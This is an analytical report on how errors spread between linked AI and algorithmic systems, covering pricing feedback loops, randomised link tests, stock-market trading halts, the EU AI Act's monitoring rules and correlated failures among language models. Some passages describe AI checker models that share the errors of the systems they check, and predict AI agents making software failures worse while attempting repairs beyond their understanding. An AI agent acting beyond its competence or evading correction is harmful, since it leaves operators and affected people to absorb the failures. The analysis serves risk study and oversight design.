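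Raising prices by 4% instead of 2% would shorten the test to about 160 days, but *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) points out that more noise also makes the live outputs worse. Wager and colleagues show that subtracting the predictable part of the downstream output also helps. If the day of the week and earlier forecasts explain enough to reduce the unexplained variation from 5% to 2%, about 100 days would be enough. The shop could also shorten the test by tossing a separate coin for each of several hundred products, as long as one product's price doesn't affect another's forecast.

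A same-day comparison will not detect an effect if the forecasting company retrains its model only on Sundays. The shop would then have to randomise whole weeks, which gives far fewer comparisons. The companies should also choose which delay to test before they see the results. If they try 20 delays, on average one will pass the usual 5% test of significance even if there is no link.

**Spillover between days.** Suppose the forecast responds by 0.55 to today's price and by another 0.55 to yesterday's. If the shop strictly alternated between raised and normal prices, the forecast would be 1.1% higher every day, and the test would find no difference. If a coin toss decided each day's price instead, comparing raised-price days with normal-price days would correctly give 0.55 for the same-day effect. A lasting price rise would have twice that effect, and the companies would find the other half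 only by also comparing each forecast with the previous day's coin toss.

A small random change to an output measures only the response near that output. Adding one percentage point to a kidney-injury score does not affect staff unless it pushes the score across the alert threshold. Wager and colleagues extend their method to such thresholds by combining many local measurements into one curve.

A shop that doesn't want to charge customers extra can lower its prices on random days instead. Randomly varying decisions about medical treatment or loans is much harder to justify, but an organisation could randomise only borderline cases. If the alert threshold is a 10% risk, the hospital could decide at random whether to issue an alert for patients with a risk between 9% and 11%, for whom the threshold is close to arbitrary. But the results would reveal little about patients with a risk of 40%.

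*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* describes adding the noise secretly, which may be acceptable for search results but would not be for treatment. The EU AI Act's rules for testing high-risk systems on people before release offer a stricter model. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that such tests generally require an approved plan, informed consent, a right to withdraw and reversible decisions. These rules don't cover a link test on a system already in use. Consent would also be incomplete, because a link test may affect people who are subject only to the downstream system's decisions and whom nobody would have asked.

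### Ways to slow or stop a spread

An operator that finds a link can limit how fast its outputs change. With a limit of 5% a day, the book about flies would have taken about 254 days to climb from $100 to $23.7 million, instead of 52. The limit gives people time to notice but doesn't stop the growth, and it has no effect on an error that grows by less than 5% a day. It also delays justified changes. A seller whose costs rise by 30% would need six days to pass on the increase.

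*Staggered retraining*, in which systems take turns to update, can stop them from overcorrecting together. Suppose two navigation apps forecast the travel time on the same road, and each extra minute in either forecast puts off enough drivers to shorten the real time by 0.75 minutes. If both apps retrain at once, their errors change sign and grow by half each round. If they take turns, the errors shrink by about a quarter for each pair of updates. But staggering doesn't help when systems reinforce each other, as on the shopping site, where errors kept growing even when the two models took turns. It also leaves some models out of date for longer, and someone has to coordinate the retraining schedule.

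A system can check its inputs against independent reference data. For AI scribes, Togunwa and Platt suggest checking notes against a sample of recorded consultations, though keeping the recordings raises questions of privacy. A reference can reveal an error only if it doesn't share that error. American trading halts depend on the S&P 500 index, so the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group asked in its 2021 report for a second organisation to calculate the index separately. This protects against a fault in the calculation, but if the trades took place at wrong prices, both calculations would give the same wrong index.

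Using one model to check another has the same weakness. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a survey in which British business leaders reported doing this, and 56% said they had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later turned out to be wrong or misleading. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, and a checking model misses one error in ten. About ten errors get through if the checker's misses are unrelated to the first system's errors, but all 100 may get through if both models learned the same mistake from the same data.

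A *fallback rule* determines what a system does when an input is missing or implausible. The supply-chain software that recorded a failed call as an order of zero had a bad fallback rule. Repeating last week's order and marking it as a guess would mislead the supplier less. Even a sensible fallback can fail if many companies use it at once. If 50 shops lose their forecasts during a heatwave and all repeat last week's orders for water, their supplier sees steady demand and makes no more than usual.

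### Trading halts since 2010

Stock exchanges have the longest record with emergency stops. After the flash crash, American exchanges began to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. Moise (2023) reports that there were too many halts in large companies' shares, that erroneous trades set off some of them, and that the auctions that restarted trading worked poorly. From 2013 the exchanges introduced a different system, "limit up-limit down", which blocks trades outside a moving price band and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band.

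The new system also performed badly on 24 August 2015. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many shares. Nearly half of the securities in such funds weren't yet trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, because other safeguards had delayed them. Traders therefore lacked current prices for those securities, and the funds' own prices plunged. A safeguard in one part of the market had removed reference data that another part needed. The missing prices can't be the whole explanation, since a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly although all Nasdaq shares had opened on time.

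The United States also halts its whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. The 7% halt was triggered four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges, in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, also judged them effective. Neither source is neutral, because exchanges and trading firms produced the first report and an exchange industry group produced the second.

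On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. That doesn't show that the halts failed, because investors had good reasons to sell and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts. The third halt came one second after trading opened, before most shares in the index had completed their opening auction.

The March halts also revealed a mismatch between markets. Before three of them, E-mini futures had already hit their own overnight limit of 5%. The futures exchange has since widened this limit to 7%. After a halt, the exchange now reopens five minutes before the share markets, which gives share traders a recent reference price.

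South Korea has used halts much more often. Its exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when the main index, the KOSPI, falls by 8%. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the halt on 6 November was the tenth of the year. The exchange can also restrict only the trading done by programs, a measure called a "sidecar". Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) describes a day in July when the exchange used a sidecar first and the index still fell by more than 8%. A pause gives people time to discover that a price is wrong, as in the flash crash, but it helps much less when prices are falling because of real bad news.

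Few other fields can stop everything for 15 minutes. A hospital that switches off a faulty model still has to treat its patients, so it needs a fallback that staff have practised using.

### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act is the most directly relevant rule. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale and, where relevant, to include in that monitoring "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems". Amendments in July 2026 did not change this wording.

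The start date of Article 72 is not entirely clear. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 72 is in a chapter that the regulation did not postpone, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert reads the law the same way for AI in regulated products in *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*.

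The article probably has little practical effect yet. Providers are supposed to monitor whether their systems meet requirements that don't apply until 2027 or 2028, and the rules that define a high-risk system take effect on the same dates. The Act generally won't apply to systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

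Article 72 also doesn't give a provider any right to data from an unrelated company, and most software for pricing, ordering and navigation isn't high-risk under the Act. Regulators, however, can demand full access to a high-risk system's documentation and training data and, with a reasoned request, its source code, as Osborne Clarke's text shows. An authority that suspected a chain of errors could therefore examine the systems at both ends.

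The Act's rules on serious incidents are poorly suited to chains of AI systems. A provider must report an incident once it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. In a chain, the downstream provider may find that its model worked as designed and that the error came from its input data, and the upstream provider may never hear of the harm.

Rules for particular industries fill some of the gaps:

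- **Medical devices.** Manufacturers in the EU can build the monitoring that Article 72 requires into what device law already demands of them. In the United States, Togunwa and Platt write that AI scribes have no clear classification from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.
- **Banks.** The Federal Reserve's guidance is not enforceable and is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents. It also excludes simple fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, which would seem to cover pricing rules like the booksellers'.
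- **Stock exchanges.** Under rules described in a 2022 SEC document, American exchanges must take part in tests of the market-wide halts and jointly analyse each one that occurs. This is the clearest example here of a duty to investigate across organisations, though it starts only after a market-wide halt.

Public incident databases could help show how often errors cross between systems. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near-harm, which visitors can browse by incident, by the organisations involved or by several classification schemes. In one entry from 2026, an AI scribe reportedly added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's record. To trace whether that error spread, an investigator would need to know which programs read the record before anyone corrected it. None of the database's main views is organised by such links between systems. Even a database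 with a field for them would miss most cases, because people can report only the links they have noticed.

### Trade secrets and competition law

Companies often refuse to reveal how their models work, and the Federal Reserve's guidance accepts that banks may not receive a vendor's code or data. A link test is still possible because it uses only outputs. The upstream company could give an independent body its list of randomly chosen days, and the downstream company could give it forecasts for the same period. The body would then report the pass-through without showing either company the other's data.

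The RealPage settlement restricts the use of rivals' recent confidential data because such data can help keep prices high. When the systems belong to competitors, knowing the measured pass-through could have the same effect. A seller that knows its rival matches 55% of every price rise knows it will lose fewer customers by raising its own price. Competitors would also take a legal risk if they agreed on when one of them would charge more, even for a test. It would be safer for a regulator to commission the test and keep the result.

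The EU's AI regulators must already report to competition authorities each year anything they find that might matter for competition law. This could reveal hidden links between pricing systems, but it also gives companies a reason not to volunteer for a test. If the test finds a link, the company then has evidence that its own mistakes harm others.

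## Could such a chain of errors cause a catastrophe?

None of the documented cases so far has been a catastrophe. The argument that a chain of errors could cause one has four premises:

1. Data about the world increasingly link separate AI systems.
2. Some of these links let errors grow or stay hidden.
3. Errors can spread faster than people correct them.
4. Some chains reach systems whose failure is very harmful or hard to reverse.

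A catastrophe here means something like the loss of electricity or hospital care across a whole region, with many deaths. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider worse outcomes, including human extinction and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. They warn that evidence for one step towards such an outcome doesn't support the other steps, and that a claim of severe disruption is weaker than a claim of permanent loss.

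Their warning applies to the four premises too, because a catastrophe requires all four to hold in a single chain. There seems to be no documented case of this. The booksellers' prices grew fast, but nothing important depended on them. Hospital models can affect whether patients live, but in the Toronto study each simulated retraining changed accuracy only slightly. In 2010, trading programs acted faster than their owners could respond, but prices recovered.

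### Links that shrink errors and links that hide them

The best-measured case of an algorithm's output changing real-world data comes from the housing market. The American property website Zillow publishes an automatic estimate of each home's value, called the Zestimate. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) studied its effect on sales in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*. A home with a high estimate may simply be a better home, so they looked at days when an update to Zillow's algorithm made estimates jump although the homes hadn't changed. An estimate that was 1% higher led sellers to ask 0.73% more. For a given asking price, it also raised the final sale price by 0.08%. Zillow then used the asking and sale prices to update its estimates for similar homes.

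Zillow's valuation software can therefore affect any other company's valuation software that reads sale prices. It is harder to show that such links are becoming more common, because nobody has a list of them to count. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) forecasts that networks of AI systems will be larger, faster and more densely connected than networks of people. The number of links matters because, according to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025), how far a failure can spread depends heavily on how connected the systems are. Its example is a power cut that takes down the internet, which causes further power cuts.

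The Zillow study is also the best evidence that errors fade. Suppose the estimate for one home is 10% too high, so the seller asks 7.3% too much. If the estimates for ten neighbouring homes each average ten asking prices, including this one, each rises by only 0.73%. The error has spread to ten more homes, but their errors add up to 7.3%, less than the original 10%. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations based on their measurements. They also found that when the start of the COVID-19 pandemic pushed prices up in some neighbourhoods and down in others for no lasting reason, the differences disappeared within a few months.

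That test can't show what happens when an error shifts every home's estimate in the same direction. If an update made all estimates 10% too high, averaging over neighbours wouldn't reduce the error. Assuming new estimates matched asking prices exactly, the error would fall to 7.3%, then 5.4%, then 3.9%, and would take eight rounds to drop below 1%. It would still fade because each step passes on less error than it receives. The danger lies in links that pass on as much error as they receive, or more, and nobody has measured the pass-through for most real links.

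Errors can also build up without any single step looking bad. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5, an early language model, rewrote 100 news articles eight times in different styles. The share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60%, although each rewrite reduced the number of correct answers by only about 6% on average. A current model would probably lose less information, and a program that could consult the original article could have recovered what was lost.

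### Speed, and harm that nobody can undo

Speed matters because it affects how much an error grows before something stops it. In the shopping-site loop, errors grew by 15% a round. An error would reach 1.7 times its original size if the two systems retrained weekly and someone noticed after four weeks, but 29 times if they updated hourly and someone noticed after a day.

The flash crash is the clearest real example of programs acting too fast for people to respond. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that competition forces traders to use programs faster than their human overseers, so no firm can easily slow down alone. But an automatic five-second pause helped to end the fall in E-mini futures, so other software may be able to stop errors that spread too fast for people. A stronger version of the premise would have to show that errors can also spread too fast for automatic safeguards.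 The same 2025 report says that, as far as its authors knew, nobody had yet seen chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems.

Kolt and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes act before the evidence is complete. When harm multiplies, each delay does more damage than the last, while the burden of a precaution often grows at a steady rate. This reasoning is sound for a loop like the shopping site's but much weaker for one like Zillow's, where most errors disappear if everyone waits.

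Waiting is also riskier when the harm is irreversible, like a patient's death, than when it can be corrected, like an excessive rent that a landlord can refund. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, prove in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that monitoring can't replace prevention when an AI agent takes an irreversible action. Their proof assumes that no review can intercept the action, which already contains much of the conclusion, and their numbers are only illustrative. Whether the result applies in practice depends on whether someone can intercept the action. That may be impossible for a trade that completes in a thousandth of a second, but it is possible for a hospital order that takes two days to arrive.

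Finance at least has institutions for this kind of problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) reports that the UK Treasury Committee recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026, because existing tools for protecting the financial system were designed around human failures. According to the paper, the equivalent risks in other fields are less clear.

### What usually dampens an error

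Physical limits stop many errors from growing. A warehouse can hold only so much, and a factory can't make more than its machines allow. But reaching a limit can itself be harmful, as when a hospital's stock of a drug falls to zero. Physical limits also do little to stop errors in prices and records from growing, because software can change these without moving anything.

**Independent information** corrects errors if people or programs have it and use it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether language models' errors had spread to human forecasters. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimated probabilities for 568 questions on the forecasting website Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Spiro then looked at 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November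 2022. People's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no further than learning more about the true outcome could explain.

The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, so it may have missed a small effect. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than those models, so they had little reason to defer to them. As models improve, people have better reasons to follow them, and human forecasts may contain less independent information.

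**Human review** weakens as the number of decisions grows. Checking 100 orders for three minutes each takes a buyer five hours. If agents place 10,000 orders, the same check takes 500 hours, so people will see only the orders that software selects. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts a related problem for teams that let AI agents repair software failures. The agents will fix most failures, but one day they will try to repair something they don't understand and make it worse. People will join late and have to sort out both the original fault and the failed repairs. This prediction is plausible, but it is an opinion.

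**Profit** gives people a reason to look for other people's mistakes. A trader who knows that electricity is too expensive can sell it, which pushes the price down. Faster programs could correct prices sooner, unless they all rely on the same model and share its mistake. Profit doesn't help correct errors outside markets, since nobody can make money by trading against a wrong diagnosis in a patient's record.

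Autonomous systems could also strengthen some of the forces that dampen errors, for example by checking every order instead of a sample. *SoK* (2026), a review of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, raises the research question of when AI amplifies failures instead of dampening them, and when protective AI makes a cascade worse.

### Systems that fail on the same cases

A backup, such as a second model that checks the first, helps little if both make the same errors. If each is wrong in 10% of cases, both are wrong at once in only 1% of cases when their errors are unrelated, but in 10% when their errors are the same.

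*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani et al., 2023) examined nine commercial systems, three each for recognising spoken commands, emotions in faces and the sentiment of text. On one set of recordings, the three speech systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been unrelated, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. Joint failures were more common than chance would predict on all 11 datasets. Improving one system did little to reduce them. When a system improved, cases that both of the others got wrong made up 27% of its earlier mistakes but only 10% of the mistakes it corrected.

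The systems were in commercial use, but the tests used standard datasets, not records of real customers. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) quotes Toups as saying that the team didn't know where the systems were deployed or who depended on them. The study therefore shows that the systems shared errors, but not how many people they shut out of a service.

Systems can also fail on the same cases without a common defect, simply because those cases are hard. Suppose two models never fail on easy questions and fail half the time, independently, on the hard fifth. Each is wrong on 10% of all questions, and both are wrong on 5%, five times the 1% predicted by multiplying their error rates. Toups and colleagues deliberately didn't correct for difficulty because it depends on who is answering. For example, the researchers had no trouble identifying the emotions in faces that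 all three systems got wrong.

The results of later studies of language models have depended on this choice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a four-option question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even if they came from different companies. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) analysed similar data with a statistical model that allows for question difficulty, including how tempting each wrong option is. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some became slightly negative.

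But the correction can also hide real shared errors. When Jo and colleagues applied it only to OpenAI's models, the models seemed unrelated, although they probably share much of their training. The correlation appeared once the analysis included other companies' models. If all the models in a sample have the same blind spot, the method attributes the resulting errors to hard questions.

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), published on the website Future Shock in August 2026, makes a broader comparison. It reports that the typical agreement in failure between models was 0.498 beyond what chance would produce. After correcting for difficulty, the typical remaining correlation was −0.018. The study is weak evidence on its own because it appeared on the site's own pages with "Beacon Bot" as co-author, only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had enough data to compare,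 and outsiders can't repeat the full analysis from the published data. Its main result deserves some trust because Jo and colleagues found the same pattern, but it is open to the same objection. Zinner also found that severely conflicting instructions made joint failures about four times as common, so a shared bad input can make models fail together even if they usually fail separately.

For someone who relies on a backup, how often both systems fail together matters more than why. In the example with easy and hard questions, the second model catches only half of the first one's mistakes, even though the two share no defect. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy. If all models find a case hard, a model from another vendor won't help, but a stock count, a thermometer or a person might.

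Combining many models has had disappointing results for the same reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them. Weaker models in the vote explain some of the gap, but models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Averaging their answers didn't reduce the bias at all, though it would have cut the bias almost fourfold if the models' errors had been unrelated.

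Careful selection recovers part of the benefit. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) chose groups of five models whose writing differed most in structure, and these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups. More accurate models can also help, even if they share a larger proportion of their errors. Two models that are each wrong 20% of the time, with half of their errors in common, fail together in 10% of cases. Two models that are each wrong 5% of the time, with 80% of their errors in common, fail together in only 4%.

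The worst case is a fault in one model that thousands of agents use. If 1,000 agents each fail independently on one day in 100, about ten fail every day and the others can cover for them. If they all depend on one model that fails on one day in 100, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 fail on the same day. Nagaraj and Lee show that adding more agents of the same kind can't remove this risk.

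### From a power forecast to a hospital ward

In an invented scenario, a model overestimates a region's electricity demand for a week, and the price of power rises. Customers use less because of the price, so demand turns out lower than forecast. The operators conclude that the high price prevented a shortage and don't look for an error. Meanwhile, the high price leads a scheduling program at an intravenous fluid factory to cut output. Hospitals receive less fluid than they ordered, and some of their ordering agents respond by ordering more.

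| Link | Status | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast raises the price of power | Simulated for a similar route, from weather forecast to price | Traders with better forecasts |
| Lower demand hides the error | Assumed | A good estimate of how customers respond to prices |
| The factory cuts output by 20% | Assumed | A fixed-price power contract |
| Ordering agents double their orders | Over-ordering simulated; doubling by hospitals assumed | A cap on orders |
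| Hospitals run out and patients suffer | Assumed | Larger stocks or a substitute |

Real companies amplify swings in demand, but the documented effect is modest and doesn't come from hospitals' AI agents. So no link in this chain has been documented in the form the scenario requires.

How bad the shortage gets depends on the ordering link. Suppose ten hospitals each use 1,000 bags a day and hold 3,000 in stock. The factory normally supplies 10,000 a day and now supplies 8,000. If every hospital orders as usual, each receives 800 bags a day and uses up 1,400 of its reserve in a week, so no hospital runs out.

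Suppose five hospitals double their orders and the supplier shares out the bags in proportion to orders. Those five receive about 1,067 bags a day, more than they need, while the other five receive about 533 and run out on the seventh day. The total shortfall is the same in both cases, but over-ordering has concentrated it in half of the hospitals.

The link from the power price to the factory is the easiest to break. A fixed-price contract would remove the factory's reason to cut output, so the electricity error would never reach a hospital. Even if the error passed through every link, the result would be a serious regional shortage that ends when production recovers. The shortage would become a catastrophe only if it lasted much longer or involved something patients can't survive even a day without.

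A shared error could produce almost the same events. If the forecasting model, the factory's program and the ordering agents all relied on one faulty prediction of extreme heat, power prices would rise, output would fall and orders would surge at about the same time. An investigator might mistake these effects of a single error for a chain in which each system misled the next. In that case, correcting the price of power would protect the factory but wouldn't stop the hospitals from over-ordering. Timing could help distinguish the two cases, because an error that passes from system to system should reach the hospitals only after deliveries have fallen.

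### Sudden collapse and slow corruption

When a shortage is sudden, nurses find empty shelves, managers call the supplier, and they can trace the error back from that date. But records can become less accurate for years without an event like this to reveal the problem.

Suppose software that transfers and summarises medical records drops 1% of the remaining penicillin allergy warnings each year. Of 100,000 patients with the allergy, about 9,600 would have no warning in their records after ten years. The loss in any one year would not stand out, and a test against recent records would miss most of the total loss, as happens when models are tested on AI-written notes.

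The forces that limit a sudden failure are weak here. No physical resource runs out, nobody makes money by finding a missing allergy, and no sharp change triggers an emergency stop. The best protection is independent information, such as the patient's own memory, but that doesn't help if the patient is unconscious. Once someone discovers the fault, the hospital can restore most of the warnings from its original notes if it has kept them. Otherwise, even though no single event looked like a disaster, much of the loss may be permanent.

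Slow corruption can also make a sudden failure worse. In the fluid scenario, a ten-day reserve would have protected every hospital, because even those that received only 533 bags a day would have used about a third of it in the week. But if small errors had built up until the stock records showed ten days' supply when the shelves held three, managers would have seen no reason to ration the fluid until it was nearly gone.
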